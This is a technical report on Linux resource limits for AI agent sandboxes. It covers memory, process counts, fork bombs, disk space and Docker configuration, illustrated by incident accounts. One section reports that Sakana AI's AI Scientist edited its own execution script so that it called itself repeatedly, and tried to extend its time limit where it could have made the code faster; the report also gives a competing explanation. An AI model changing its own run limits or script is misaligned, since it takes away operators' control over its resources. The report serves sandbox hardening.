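Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded memory use from three agent sessions at 50 times the original speed. The sessions' combined peak memory use was about 1,233 MB, but they shared only 1,100 MB. Without further controls, the kernel killed one of the three processes. When *AgentCgroup* delayed memory requests from the two low-priority sessions, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. The replay covered only memory use, so it doesn't show how a model would have responded to the kill.

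Their measurements of live agents suggest that an agent could easily rerun a killed command. In 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, with a maximum of 56. Most of these repeats were probably ordinary attempts to fix a bug. Some sessions also accumulated up to 502 MB of memory across attempts.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that under a memory limit high enough for the first attempts, the kernel may still kill a process by the fifth. They didn't test this, because the containers had no memory limits. Some of the accumulated memory may have been page cache, which the kernel could have dropped. The risk is greater when the memory belongs to leftover processes or to files in `/dev/shm`, which remain when the model repeats the command.

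A rerun without changes can succeed if another process was using a lot of memory the first time. If the suite itself needs too much memory, the model has to change something, such as the number of workers. In the second case above, `pytest -n 8` would need about 1,720 MiB for its workers instead of 3,440 MiB, and the whole sandbox would use less than 2,400 MiB.

A memory kill can turn a correct solution into a failed benchmark task. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal, changed its tasks' time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0. Its developers first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but the developers don't report how many of the earlier errors were memory kills. They also consider any change to an agent's resources a reason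 to rerun all trials, because scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

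## Process counts and fork bombs

A program can make a machine unusable without using much memory by starting so many processes that nothing else can start. A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself. An agent can write one by accident, for example if a script runs the test suite and one of the tests runs the script. The cgroup setting `pids.max` guards against this.

### What pids.max counts

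`pids.max` caps the total number of tasks in a cgroup and all the groups below it. Each thread is a task, so a process with 20 threads counts as 20 tasks. When the group reaches its limit, `fork` and `clone`, the system call that also creates threads, fail with EAGAIN, but programs that are already running continue.

Unlike the per-user limit set by `ulimit -u`, `pids.max` applies to root and counts only tasks in the group. According to Heo, no `fork` or `clone` can take a group over its limit, but a group can still exceed it if an operator lowers the setting or moves running processes into the group. The kernel then leaves the existing tasks alone but allows no new ones until the count falls below the limit.

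Threads can use up the limit during ordinary work. On a 64-core host, a numerical library may start 64 threads in each process, so `pytest -n 16` can need 1,024 tasks for its workers alone. Under a limit of 512, some tests fail with "can't start new thread". Setting `OMP_NUM_THREADS=2` often reduces the total to about 32.

An operator can choose a limit by running typical tasks and reading `pids.peak`, the highest count the group has reached. A limit of several times that peak leaves room for unusual builds and still stops a fork bomb early. `pids.current` shows the present count, and the `max` entry in `pids.events` shows how often the group has hit its limit.

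The agent program can compare the `max` entry before and after each tool call, as it can with `oom_kill` for memory. On current kernels it should read the file of the group that has the limit, because a child group's file doesn't count failures caused by a parent's limit.

Kerrisk's *cgroups/fork_bomb.c* (2024) is a safe program for testing `pids.max`. One parent process starts a chosen number of children, which only sleep, and stops at the first failed `fork`. The program waits for a key press before it begins, so the user can first move it into a cgroup. If it is alone in a group with a `pids.max` of 20, it can start 19 children.

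### How fast a fork bomb grows

Kerrisk's program adds one process at a time. In a real fork bomb, the copies also make copies, so the number of processes can double at each step. Starting from one process, nine doublings give 512 processes and fifteen give 32,768. If each `fork` takes 0.1 ms of processor time, eight cores can create 32,768 processes in about 0.4 seconds. That is too fast for a person to react, and probably too fast for an agent program that checks the sandbox once a second.

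For a long time, the default limit on process IDs on a Linux machine was 32,768. Many distributions now raise it to about four million, which a fork bomb starting from one process would reach after 22 doublings. Containers on one host share its process IDs, so a fork bomb in a sandbox without a process limit can prevent all the others from starting a command.

A memory cap may not stop this in time. Heo's specification justifies a separate controller on the grounds that a fork bomb is likely to run out of tasks before it reaches a memory limit. Whether it does depends on how much memory each copy needs beyond what it shares with its parent:

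| Doublings | Processes | Memory at 100 KiB per copy | Memory at 1 MiB per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 50 MiB | 512 MiB |
| 12 | 4,096 | 400 MiB | 4 GiB |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.1 GiB | 32 GiB |

Under a 4 GiB memory cap, the smaller program could use up all 32,768 process IDs without an out-of-memory (OOM) kill. The larger one would reach the memory cap after 12 doublings. *Fork bomb* describes a test in which memory ran out before process IDs. A small C program ran in an emulated machine, and the shell stopped responding for a few seconds until the OOM killer ended the program and the system recovered. The emulated machine probably had little memory.

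The OOM killer does not reliably stop a fork bomb even when memory runs out, because by default it kills one process at a time and the remaining copies can immediately replace it. A sandbox needs caps on both memory and the number of processes. With a `pids.max` of 512, the fork bomb in the table stops growing after nine doublings, when it uses 50 MiB or 512 MiB depending on the memory per process.

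### After the limit has stopped the growth

At this point the host and the other sandboxes still work, but the affected sandbox is nearly useless. It holds 512 tasks, and whenever one exits, another copy can take its place.

How much processor time the copies use depends on the program. A C program that calls `fork` in a loop keeps calling it after each failure, so hundreds of copies compete for the processors. If the agent program is in the same group and the group has a quota of two CPUs, the agent program gets roughly 1/500 of that time. Work that needs one second of processor time could then take more than four minutes. Copies of a bash script use less processor time, because bash waits 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between attempts before giving up.

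Even on a fast machine, the agent can't clean up as usual with `ps` and `pkill`, because these commands and the new shell that would run them all need new processes. Each attempt fails with "Resource temporarily unavailable". The word "temporarily" may lead the model to retry the command, which can't help while the copies keep the group at its process limit.

A bash shell that is already open can still run `kill`, which is built in and doesn't need a new process. Software outside the sandbox can also move a shell into the full group, because the kernel doesn't apply `pids.max` to moves, but neither shell can start `ps`.

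It is better to reserve some process slots for the agent program and a rescue shell. If the whole sandbox has a `pids.max` of 512 and the agent's commands run in a child cgroup with a limit of 480, a fork bomb in that cgroup leaves at least 32 slots for the agent program and the shell, as long as both are in a different child cgroup.

### Killing a program that keeps forking

Suppose a rescue shell lists the 480 processes in the commands' group and kills them one by one. As soon as the first one is gone, another copy can fork, and the new process has an ID that isn't on the list. By the time the shell finishes, the group may be full of new processes.

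This problem is older than agents. Xen Project's *Killing Processes that Don't Want to be Killed* uses the example of a student's program in an automated grading system and warns that killing it reliably is harder than it looks. The same article appeared on the Linux news site LWN as *Killing processes that don't want to die* (2018), where one reader recommended first sending every process SIGSTOP, which pauses it, and then SIGKILL. Another reader objected to relying on speed, arguing that however fast the killing program is, there could always be 2, 3 or 20 processes forking at once.

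Pausing a fork bomb's processes before killing them works better in a group that has already reached its process limit. Paused processes still count toward the limit, so the copies still running can't start replacements. Without a limit, they can keep forking until the last one is paused. Hostile code can also send SIGCONT to resume the paused copies.

An operator can pause all the processes in a group by writing `1` to its `cgroup.freeze` file. Freezing may take a moment, and the `frozen` entry in `cgroup.events` changes to 1 when it finishes. The processes then use no processor time, and the operator can check which command started them before killing them.

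If nobody needs to examine the processes, `cgroup.kill` is simpler. Brauner (2021), in *cgroup*, explains how it deals with processes that are forking at that moment. The kernel first marks the group as being killed. It then goes through the group's processes, sends each one SIGKILL, and removes the mark at the end. A `fork` that is under way can go two ways:

- The parent receives SIGKILL before it has committed to the `fork`. The kernel notices the signal and abandons the `fork`.
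- The parent has already committed. When the child joins the group, the kernel sees the mark and kills the child before it runs any of its own code.

The original version of `cgroup.kill`, introduced in Linux 5.14, had a small gap that could let a child process survive and restart a fork bomb. A parent could commit to a `fork` just before the kernel marked the group to be killed. If the kernel then went through all the processes and removed the mark before the child joined the group, it missed the child.

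Heo raised the possibility in January 2025 that a child forked during a kill could survive it. Butt (2025) fixed this by adding a counter to each group that goes up by one with every kill. The kernel records the counter's value early in a `fork` and checks it again once the child has joined the group. If the value has changed, the kernel kills the child. Butt also requested the fix for maintained older kernels from 5.14 on, so a host with current updates should have it. On a host without it, the agent program can write to `cgroup.kill` again if the `populated` entry in `cgroup.events` is still 1 after a short wait.

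Killing a container's first process also kills everything else in the container if the container has its own process numbering. Brauner points out that this fails for containers that share their numbering with the host or with other containers. Writing to `cgroup.kill` works regardless of the numbering, but it also kills the program that writes to the file if that program is in the group. An agent program should therefore run its commands in a separate group or leave the kill to software outside the sandbox.

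### Processes that have ended but still count

When a process ends, the kernel frees its memory but keeps a small record with its ID and exit code. The process is then a zombie until its parent reads the exit code, which is called reaping. Most parents do this immediately, but if one never does, its zombies accumulate, and each one counts toward `pids.max`.

Heo (2015), in *cgroup*, called the pids controller of the time "completely broken" because the kernel stopped counting a task as soon as it exited. A program could use up the machine's process IDs with zombies without reaching its own limit. With Heo's fix, the kernel lowers the count only when it frees the task's record.

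Zombies count toward `pids.current` but don't appear in `cgroup.procs`, so a group can seem full while its process list is almost empty. Ordinary threads also make the count higher than the number of processes listed, so `cgroup.threads`, which lists every live thread, is the better file for comparison. For example, if a group with no child groups has a `pids.current` of 512 and 40 lines in `cgroup.threads`, the other 472 tasks are probably zombies.

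Agent sandboxes are prone to accumulating zombies, which are finished processes that count toward the process limit until they are reaped. If a command starts a background process and then exits, the background process usually passes to the container's first process, which should reap it when it ends. If the first process is an agent program, it may not have been written to do this. If each tool call leaves one zombie behind, a sandbox with a limit of 512 can't start new processes after about 500 calls, even though no single command did anything unusual. Docker's `--init` option avoids this by running a small program as the first process to reap any processes it inherits.

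SIGKILL has no effect on a zombie, since the process has already ended. To remove the zombie, someone has to fix the parent so that it reaps its children, or kill it. Killing the parent passes its zombies to another process, normally the first one in the container, which can reap them.

### The AI Scientist's self-starting script

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, writes and runs machine-learning experiments and drafts papers about them. When Sakana AI introduced it in 2024, the company described a run in which the system edited its experiment code so that the script called itself endlessly. According to the accompanying paper, the number of Python processes grew until someone intervened. The paper also describes a run that saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

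In another case, the experiments hit a time limit, and the system tried to change the code to allow more time instead of making the code faster. Sakana AI described these cases as the system modifying its own execution script, and recommended sandboxing.

One reply to this account was that the model appears to have edited a timer in the experiment script, which it had been told to edit, and not in the supervising program. In the released version, the supervising program is a separate file with its own timeout, and the prompts contain no instruction to leave timers alone. The self-starting script may also have come from a misunderstanding. The model was told that a certain command would run after each change, and it may have read this as an instruction to run the command itself. These explanations seem plausible but are hard to confirm, because the released logs don't include the runs in question.

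`pids.max` would have kept the growing number of Python processes from taking over the machine, but it might have taken a long time to stop the growth. If each copy used ten tasks, ran an experiment for an hour before starting the next copy, and then kept running, a limit of 512 would stop the chain after about two days. If each copy exited after starting its successor, the count would never grow enough to reach the limit.

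A timer in the supervising program, combined with `cgroup.kill`, would have ended the loop in either case, but the edited script would still be on disk and would restart the loop when somebody ran it again. The timer also has to be outside the code the model can edit. Neither measure would have prevented the terabyte of files, because that requires a limit on disk space.

### A start-up hook that opened two more sessions

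In 2026 a developer left a computer running at 2 a.m. and found it frozen at 11, with hundreds of copies of Claude Code open. *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code* traces this to a hook, an action that Claude Code runs at a specific point in a session. The developer had set the hook to run at the start of every session, and it launched two more sessions in the background. Each of those ran the same hook, so eight rounds would produce 511 sessions, including the first.

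The developer, who posts as offbyone42, explained on Hacker News that the start-up hook was meant to catch sessions that another hook had missed. That other hook summarised each conversation when a session ended, but it didn't always run. The developer now uses a scheduled batch job instead.

The night cost about $600 in model charges. PulseAugur, a site that summarises technology news, gives the same figure, but both summaries draw on the developer's own post, so they don't confirm each other. A higher figure of "a couple Grand" comes from a joke by a commenter who hadn't seen the bill.

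The computer ran out of memory before the bill could grow further. A Linux sandbox would probably also have reached its memory limit first. At Zheng and colleagues' figure of 185 MB per session, about 23 sessions fill a 4 GiB cap. They would reach a `pids.max` of 512 before that only if each session had more than 22 tasks.

Either limit would have kept the computer from freezing, but the bill might have been higher. Killing one session makes room for another, which can call the model again, so a sandbox that runs all night could cost more than a computer that freezes. With `memory.oom.group` set to 1, the first out-of-memory kill would have ended all the sessions in the group. A spending limit on the account would also help, since the kernel has no setting that limits spending.

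Other tools have had similar loops. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reports in *Antigravity's spaghetti code for /statusline* that a status line setting made the program start itself repeatedly on Windows, until about 1,000 copies were running.

Malicious code can also cause a fork bomb. Chen (2026) relays an account of a compromised version of litellm, a Python library for calling language models, which a plug-in had installed inside the code editor Cursor. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it started Python again. This bug created a fork bomb that crashed the machine. A process limit would have prevented the crash, but the malware could have gone on reading files and been harder to notice.

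### A faulty pgrep on a Mac

In *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, a Mac user describes a third accident, in which Claude Code used up the account's process limit. The user could not open a new terminal window or browser tab, because both need new processes. No code written by a model was involved.

Claude Code used `pgrep -P` to find a process's children, but one user's Mac had an old third-party version of `pgrep` that ignored `-P` and listed every process on the system. If Claude Code then looked up the children of each result, the first call would have led to about 540 more, one for each running process, and those to about 290,000. The user found many zombies, nearly all with Claude Code as their parent. Killing Claude Code immediately brought the process count back to about 542, and removing the old `pgrep` seems to have fixed the cause.

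Before finding the cause, the user started Claude Code through a script that ran `ulimit -u 1000`. This helped the next time, because Claude Code and its children reached their limit while other programs with a higher limit could still start processes. On Linux, the script would not help if Claude Code ran as root.

`pids.max` fits this case best. Zombies use almost no memory, so a memory cap would not have stopped them. A timeout on each tool call doesn't cover what the agent program does between calls. With a limit of 512, the host would have kept working, but the zombies were the agent program's own children, so every tool call would have failed until somebody restarted the program.

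## File sizes, disk space and disk traffic

One run of the AI Scientist wrote nearly a terabyte of saved models. To protect a disk from a run like that, an operator has to consider the size of each file, the total space files take up, and the speed at which programs read and write. `ulimit -f` limits file size, and the cgroup io controller limits speed. No cgroup controller caps total space, so that limit has to come from the filesystem or the storage beneath it.

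### The size of one file

`RLIMIT_FSIZE`, which `ulimit -f` sets, is the largest size to which a process may extend a file. A write that crosses the limit fills the file up to that size. If the process tries to write more, the kernel sends SIGXFSZ, which by default ends the process. Bash then prints "File size limit exceeded" and returns 153 (128 plus signal 25). If the process catches the signal, the write fails with EFBIG instead, according to *getrlimit(2)*. Python ignores the signal at startup, so a script usually stops with a "File too large" error and a line number.

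Bash sets the file-size limit in units of 1,024 bytes, while Docker passes the value of `--ulimit fsize=` to the kernel unchanged, in bytes. A limit of 1 GiB is therefore 1048576 in bash and 1073741824 in Docker. An operator who copies the bash number into a Docker command limits every file to 1 MiB, and many package installations will fail.

The file size limit works well against a loop that keeps writing to one log, but it doesn't protect the disk as a whole. Under a 1 GiB limit, a single process can still write a thousand files of 1 GiB each, about 1.07 TB in total, without an error.

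In one case from 2026, the code editor Cursor gave its agent's sandboxed commands separate build caches and didn't delete them afterwards. The user report *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB* describes a container that grew to 1.08 TB and nearly filled a 2 TB disk. It held 264 cache directories averaging almost 4 GB each, but the largest files listed were only about 0.7 GB, so a 1 GiB limit on file size would not have stopped any of them. Cleaning up the project didn't help either, because the caches were outside it. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug.

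### Limits on traffic

The io controller's `io.max` file sets up to four limits for each disk: bytes read per second, bytes written per second, and the number of read and write operations per second. For example, this line limits a group to writing 50 MiB and starting 1,000 write operations per second on the disk with device number 8:16:

```
8:16 wbps=52428800 wiops=1000
```

Once a group reaches either its limit on operations per second or its limit on bytes per second, further reads and writes wait, although the kernel allows short bursts above the limit. For example, with limits of 1,000 operations and 50 MiB per second, a program that writes directly to disk in 4 KiB pieces gets only about 4 MiB per second.

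`io.weight` divides a busy disk's time between groups the way `cpu.weight` divides processor time, with a default of 100. It has no effect on a group that has the disk to itself. The kernel mechanism behind it is off until an operator turns it on for each disk through `io.cost.qos` in the root group. Heo also describes `io.latency`, which sets a target for how long a group's requests may take. If the group misses its target, the kernel slows neighbouring groups with looser targets. This could keep an agent program responsive while a build uses the same disk.

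None of these settings limits how much disk space a process can use. A runaway script writing 50 MiB per second fills 100 GiB in 34 minutes. The delay can still be useful because it gives other software time to detect the problem.

### Why the stall comes later

When a program writes to a file, the kernel usually copies the data into the page cache, reports success and writes the data to disk later, a step called writeback. A write limit slows the writeback, so it may not slow the program that wrote the data.

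Suppose a sandbox has 3 GiB of memory available and a write limit of 50 MiB per second. By default, the kernel lets unwritten data grow to at most a fifth of available memory, about 600 MiB, before it makes programs wait to write more. A script that writes 400 MiB can therefore finish in under a second. If the next command saves a small change to a database and waits for it to reach the disk, that write may queue behind the script's data for up to 8 seconds. The model may then try to optimise the database, even though the script's writes caused the delay.

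A script that writes 2 GiB runs at memory speed at first and then slows to about 50 MiB per second, which can look like a bug that appears only with large inputs. The group's `io.pressure` file shows waits for the disk, as `memory.pressure` does for memory. A process waiting for the disk may not die until its request finishes, even after SIGKILL, so a timeout can take several seconds longer than expected.

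The limit works on buffered writes only if the kernel tracks which group's data it is writing out. This requires both the memory and io controllers, and support from the filesystem. Heo lists ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs as supported. On other filesystems, the kernel attributes all writeback to the root cgroup, so a sandbox can exceed its write limit with ordinary buffered writes.

The kernel can also attribute writeback to the wrong group on a supported filesystem. It tracks memory by page but assigns all of a file's writeback to one group at a time. If another group writes most of the data for a while, the kernel reassigns the file to that group. When two sandboxes write to the same file at once, such as a shared log, one can use up the other's allowance.

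### What does cap disk space

A project quota limits the disk space and the number of files that a directory tree can use. Each file has a project ID, which new files inherit from their directory, and the filesystem keeps a running total of space and files for each ID. XFS had project quotas first, and ext4 support was added in 2016, but an operator has to turn them on.

Checking disk use from time to time is a weaker substitute. *KEP-1029*, a Kubernetes proposal to measure disk use with project quotas, criticizes the existing method, which walks the directories and adds up file sizes. This is slow when there are many files, and it misses files that a program has deleted but still has open, which continue to take up space. In the proposal's example, a container with a limit of 2 MiB writes about 20 GB to such a file, and the check never detects it. On a fast disk, a program can also write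 50 GB or more between two checks a minute apart. A write limit of 100 MB per second would reduce that to about 6 GB, plus some data still in the page cache.

Code that can change the project number on its files can move them out of a project quota. The kernel blocks such changes inside a user namespace, so Kubernetes requires one for project quotas.

A separate volume or virtual disk is simpler, because the sandbox can fill only its own filesystem. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* describes giving each agent storage that no other agent can read or write. The drawback is that reserved space can go unused, so operators often use virtual disks that take up space on the host only as they fill. However, ten 50 GiB disks of this kind can still exhaust a 200 GiB host.

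For temporary files, an operator can mount a tmpfs with a fixed size, for example with Docker's `--tmpfs /tmp:size=512m`. Its files count toward the sandbox's memory cap, so the cap has to leave room for both the tmpfs and the memory that programs use. Some sandboxes keep all their files in memory. The sandbox provider Blaxel does this by default, and its *How do I resolve "ENOSPC: no space left on device" errors in sandboxes?* recommends adding memory as the short-term fix for a full disk.

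### Docker's size option

`docker run --storage-opt size=20G` limits a container's writable layer, which holds the files that the container adds or changes. On Linux, Docker documents the option for the btrfs, zfs and overlay2 storage drivers. With overlay2, the files must be on an XFS filesystem mounted with the `pquota` option, because Docker relies on project quotas. On an ext4 host, Docker refuses to start the container. A user who asked about this error in *Limit disk space in a Docker container* could not change the filesystem.

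The size option is less predictable on newer installations. Since Engine 29, a fresh Docker installation stores container files through containerd, a lower-level container runtime, instead of these drivers, which Docker now classes as deprecated. *Overlay size, as alternative to --storage-opt size=30G* (lukasmrtvy, 2025), a request to the gVisor sandbox project, reports that the option didn't work with the containerd store. A developer of gVisor, which handles a container's system calls itself, replied that the component that sets up the host filesystem has to apply the limit. Docker may have changed this since, so operators should test the option by writing a file larger than the limit.

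In *Newbie question containerd runs out of space*, a user had mounted a 100 GB disk at `/var/lib/docker`, but containerd stored its files in `/var/lib/containerd`, which was on the virtual machine's own 40 GB disk. The installation failed with "no space left on device" even though the 100 GB disk had plenty of room.

Even where the size option works, it doesn't cover volumes or host directories mounted into the container, which often include the repository the agent is editing. It also doesn't limit the container's printed output, which Docker by default saves in a log on the host with no size limit. With `--read-only`, a container can write only to the mounts the operator provides, so limiting those covers all the files it writes. `--rm` is also useful when each task gets a new container, because without it each container's files stay on disk after the container exits.

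### Running out of files before space

Every file and directory needs an inode, a record of its owner, size and location on disk. An ext4 filesystem gets a fixed number of inodes at creation, by default one for every 16 KiB of disk. A 100 GiB filesystem has about 6.5 million, and files of 4 KiB each would use them all up while taking only 25 GiB.

JavaScript projects use up inodes faster than most, because one project's dependencies can include tens of thousands of small files. At 50,000 files per copy, about 130 copies of the project would exhaust the inodes. An agent set-up that makes a fresh copy for every attempt could reach that number within days. XFS and btrfs create inodes as needed, so they rarely run out of inodes before they run out of space.

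A filesystem that runs out of inodes gives the same error as a full disk. Atlassian's *Bamboo and/or agents fail with "No space left on device"* describes build machines that failed with this error while they had enough free space. `df -h` shows free space and `df -i` shows free inodes, so a model that runs only `df -h` may conclude that the error message is wrong.

The methods that limit space don't all limit inodes:

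| Method | What it needs | Does it also limit the number of files? |
|---|---|---|
| Project quota | XFS or ext4, with quotas turned on | Yes, as a separate setting |
| Own volume or virtual disk | Storage for each sandbox | Indirectly, through its own supply of inodes |
| tmpfs with `size=` | Memory | Yes, with `nr_inodes=` |
| Docker's `size` with overlay2 | XFS with `pquota` | No |
| Podman's `size` and `inodes` with overlay | XFS with `pquota` | Yes, through `inodes` |

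Docker's quotas control only the hard limit on blocks, meaning disk space, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev. Podman's two settings are in Arch Linux's *containers-storage.conf(5)*.

### What a full disk looks like to an agent

When no space is left, a write fails with ENOSPC, which most programs print as "No space left on device". With a quota, the error may be EDQUOT ("Disk quota exceeded"), depending on the filesystem. Running programs continue as long as they don't need to write.

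A package installation may stop halfway and leave a library that exists but can't be imported. If a test log breaks off mid-line, the model may mistake this for a crash. Some programs don't check whether their last write succeeded, so they exit with code 0 and leave an incomplete file.

A full disk can also destroy source files. A Python script that opens a file with mode `"w"` empties it before writing the new contents, so if the disk is full, the write fails after the old contents are gone. Git writes new data to a temporary file and renames it when complete, so its history usually survives. However, a `git checkout` can stop partway and leave a mix of files from two versions, which the model might later commit.

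*Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache* reports that shell commands failed with "cannot create temp file for here-document: Disk quota exceeded", although the main disk had 388 GB free. A here-document is a block of text inside a shell command, which agents often use to create a file. Bash stores longer ones in `/tmp` first, and `/tmp` was a 3.6 GB tmpfs that was 80% full of Cursor's caches. The commands probably couldn't use the remaining 20% because recent versions of systemd limit each user to 80% of `/tmp` by default.

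A model can usually clean up a full disk, unlike a full process table, because `rm` needs almost no space. But deleting a large log frees no space while the server writing to it still has it open. The model has to stop the server or empty the file instead of deleting it, for example with `truncate -s 0 server.log`. An agent program can make a full disk easier to diagnose by adding the amount of free space and the number of free inodes to the output of a failed command.

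### When sandboxes share a disk

Containers on one host usually share a filesystem, and without a limit on space, `df` inside each one shows the same free space. One runaway build can then fill the filesystem and make every other agent's installations and edits fail. If the shared filesystem is also the host's root partition, the container software and the system logger can't write either.

Ext4 normally reserves 5% of its space for root so that the system can keep working when users have filled the rest. The reserve doesn't protect the host from code running as Docker's default root user, because that user is also root on the host and can use the reserved space.

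A command can fail for lack of disk space even if the agent that ran it has written nothing. In *Sandbox Code Node fails with “no space left on device”*, a user of Dify, a service for building AI applications, describes a ten-line script that only parsed data. It failed because the sandbox software couldn't save the script to its temporary directory, so no change to the script could have fixed the error. The user asked whether other runs shared that directory, which would explain the error.

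Agent programs can also fill the disk. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports that the agent's internal log grew until it filled the disk, and that they wrote a script to delete the log and stop the program. Keeping the agent program's logs and saved conversations on a separate volume prevents the logs from using up the disk space that the code it runs needs, and lets the program save its state even when the sandbox's disk is full.

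## How sandbox software applies the limits

Most people who run agents pass options to Docker, Podman or another launcher instead of writing to cgroup files. The launcher sets the limits before it starts the first process. By default, container software doesn't limit memory or processor time, and some popular agent sandboxes have no option to limit resources.

### From a container option to a kernel setting

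For `docker run --memory 4g`, Docker passes the value to runc, the program that creates the container. Runc makes a cgroup, writes 4294967296 to its `memory.max` file and starts the container's first process in that group. For `--ulimit nofile=1024`, runc calls `prlimit` on the first process, and later processes inherit the value. A command run with `docker exec` joins the same cgroup, so it shares the 4 GiB.

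A container has no resource constraints by default, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. Podman accepts the same options but limits the number of processes even if the user doesn't ask for it:

| Option | Kernel setting | Docker's default | Podman's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--memory 4g` | `memory.max` | No limit | No limit |
| `--memory-swap 6g` | `memory.swap.max`, here 2 GiB | As much swap as `--memory` | As much swap as `--memory` |
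| `--memory-reservation 1g` | `memory.low` | No protection | No protection |
| `--cpus 2` | `cpu.max` | No limit | No limit |
| `--cpu-shares 512` | `cpu.weight` | Same weight as other containers | Same weight as other containers |
| `--cpuset-cpus 0-1` | `cpuset.cpus` | All processors | All processors |
| `--pids-limit 512` | `pids.max` | No limit | 2,048 |
| `--device-write-bps /dev/sdb:50mb` | `io.max` | No limit | No limit |
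| `--ulimit nofile=1024:4096` | `prlimit` call | The limits of Docker's background service | 1,048,576 open files and as many processes |

Podman's *pids-limit.md* gives its process limit. The last entry is from Podman's *ulimit.md*, which adds that a non-root user gets their own hard limit if that is lower.

Docker's `--memory-swap` option is easy to misread because it sets the total of memory and swap. With `--memory 4g` alone, a container on a host with swap can use 4 GiB of swap as well. Setting `--memory-swap 0` doesn't prevent this, because Docker treats zero as unset. Setting both options to the same value turns swap off. CubePath, a hosting company, tested this with both set to 256 MiB and read 268435456 from `memory.max` and 0 from `memory.swap.max`. The `free` command can't confirm the setting because inside a container it reports the host's swap.

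Docker calls `--memory-reservation` a soft limit, but under cgroup v2 runc writes it to `memory.low`, which protects memory from reclaim and doesn't limit its use. Docker has no option for `memory.high`. In Podman, `--cgroup-conf=memory.high=3758096384` sets it to 3.5 GiB, and the same option can write other cgroup files, such as `memory.oom.group`.

Neither program limits all containers together by default, so the host can still run out of memory when many of them peak at once. Docker makes the kernel less likely to kill its background service when this happens, but it doesn't do the same for other services on the host. On a 32 GiB host, an operator can start the containers with `--cgroup-parent agents.slice` and give that parent group a `memory.max` of 28 GiB. If the containers together reach 28 GiB, the kernel kills a process in one of them and leaves the host's own services running.

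### One configuration for a coding agent

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example container with 2 GB of memory, two CPUs and at most 100 tasks. It mounts the code read-only, so it suits an agent that analyses a project. An agent that also edits and tests the project needs write access and higher limits. Two test workers with 64 threads each, for example, would exceed the limit of 100 tasks. The example also leaves out `--memory-swap`, so the container can use 2 GB of swap if the host has swap enabled.

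The following version is for an agent that edits code and runs its tests:

```
docker run --rm --init \
  --memory 4g --memory-swap 4g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 512 \
  --ulimit nofile=4096:65536 --ulimit core=0 \
  --ulimit fsize=4294967296 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=512m --shm-size 256m \
  -v /srv/agents/42:/workspace --env HOME=/workspace/home \
  --env PYTHON_CPU_COUNT=2 --env GOMAXPROCS=2 \
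  --env OMP_NUM_THREADS=2 --log-opt max-size=10m \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges agent-image
```

| Option | Reason for the value |
|---|---|
| `--memory 4g` | A starting figure for a test suite with a few workers, to adjust after measuring |
| `--memory-swap 4g` | Equal to `--memory`, so there is no swap and a memory leak fails quickly |
| `--cpus 2` | Lets a 32-core host run 16 busy sandboxes without contention |
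| `--pids-limit 512` | Leaves room for threaded test workers and stops a fork bomb after about nine doublings |
| `nofile=4096:65536` | Raises the usual soft limit of 1,024, and lets the model raise it further |
| `core=0` | Avoids files of several gigabytes when a large program crashes |
| `fsize=4294967296` | Ends a runaway log at 4 GiB |
| `--read-only` | Restricts writing to `/tmp`, `/dev/shm` and the mounted volume |
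| `--tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=512m` | Caps temporary files; `exec` is there because some builds run programs from `/tmp`, which Docker otherwise blocks |
| `--shm-size 256m` | Replaces Docker's default of 64 MiB, which is too small for some browser tests and PyTorch data loaders |
| `-v` and `HOME` | Puts the project and package caches on disk, in a directory with its own quota |
| The other `--env` options | Keep Python, Go and numerical libraries from starting a worker for every core of the host |
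| `--log-opt max-size=10m` | Caps the log of printed output |
| `--init` and `--rm` | Reap zombies during the run and delete the container's files after it |
| `--user`, `--cap-drop` and `no-new-privileges` | Keep the code from running as the host's root user or gaining root's powers |

Files in `/tmp` and `/dev/shm` can use up to 768 MiB of the 4 GiB, which leaves at least 3,328 MiB for programs. The three variables for processor counts matter most on large hosts. NVIDIA warns users of its agent sandboxes that `cpu.max` may allow 4 CPUs while `nproc` prints 192.

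The configuration leaves out `--ulimit nproc` because containers that run as the same user would share one process count. `docker run` doesn't offer a time limit, so the agent program needs its own timer. Network access needs separate rules. Anthropic's example turns off the network and gives the container a socket to a proxy outside.

### Who may change the limits

Code in a sandbox should not be able to raise its own limits, but letting it divide the resources it has can be useful. The kernel allows this through delegation, in which an operator hands a branch of the cgroup tree to a less privileged user. In Heo's specification, the limit files in a group's directory belong to the parent because they control the parent's resources. The operator therefore gives the user write access to the directory and its `cgroup.procs`, `cgroup.threads` and `cgroup.subtree_control` files, but not to `memory.max`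 or `pids.max`.

The user can then create child groups and set any limits on them, because the user owns their files, but the operator's limits still apply to the total. The user also can't escape those limits by moving a process to a group outside the delegated subtree. Heo explains that a move requires write access to the `cgroup.procs` file of the closest group that contains both the old and new locations. That group is above the point of delegation, so the move fails with EACCES.

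File permissions alone don't stop root in a container from changing the container's limits. A cgroup namespace hides the rest of the cgroup tree from the container, and with the mount option `nsdelegate`, which systemd turns on, the kernel also treats the namespace as a boundary. Processes inside it, even those running as root, then can't write to the limit files at its top level.

An agent program in a delegated group could use this to keep its own memory separate from that of its commands. Because a group can't contain processes and also distribute memory to child groups, the order of the steps matters:

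1. Create two child groups, `agent` and `tools`.
2. Move every process in the delegated group, including the agent program, into `agent`.
3. Write `+memory +pids` to the delegated group's `cgroup.subtree_control`.
4. Set `memory.max` and `pids.max` in `tools`, and start each command there.

In an ordinary Docker container, the first step fails because Docker mounts `/sys/fs/cgroup` read-only, so software outside the container has to create the groups. By default, the kernel doesn't limit how many groups a user can create in a delegated branch, so an operator may want to set `cgroup.max.descendants`.

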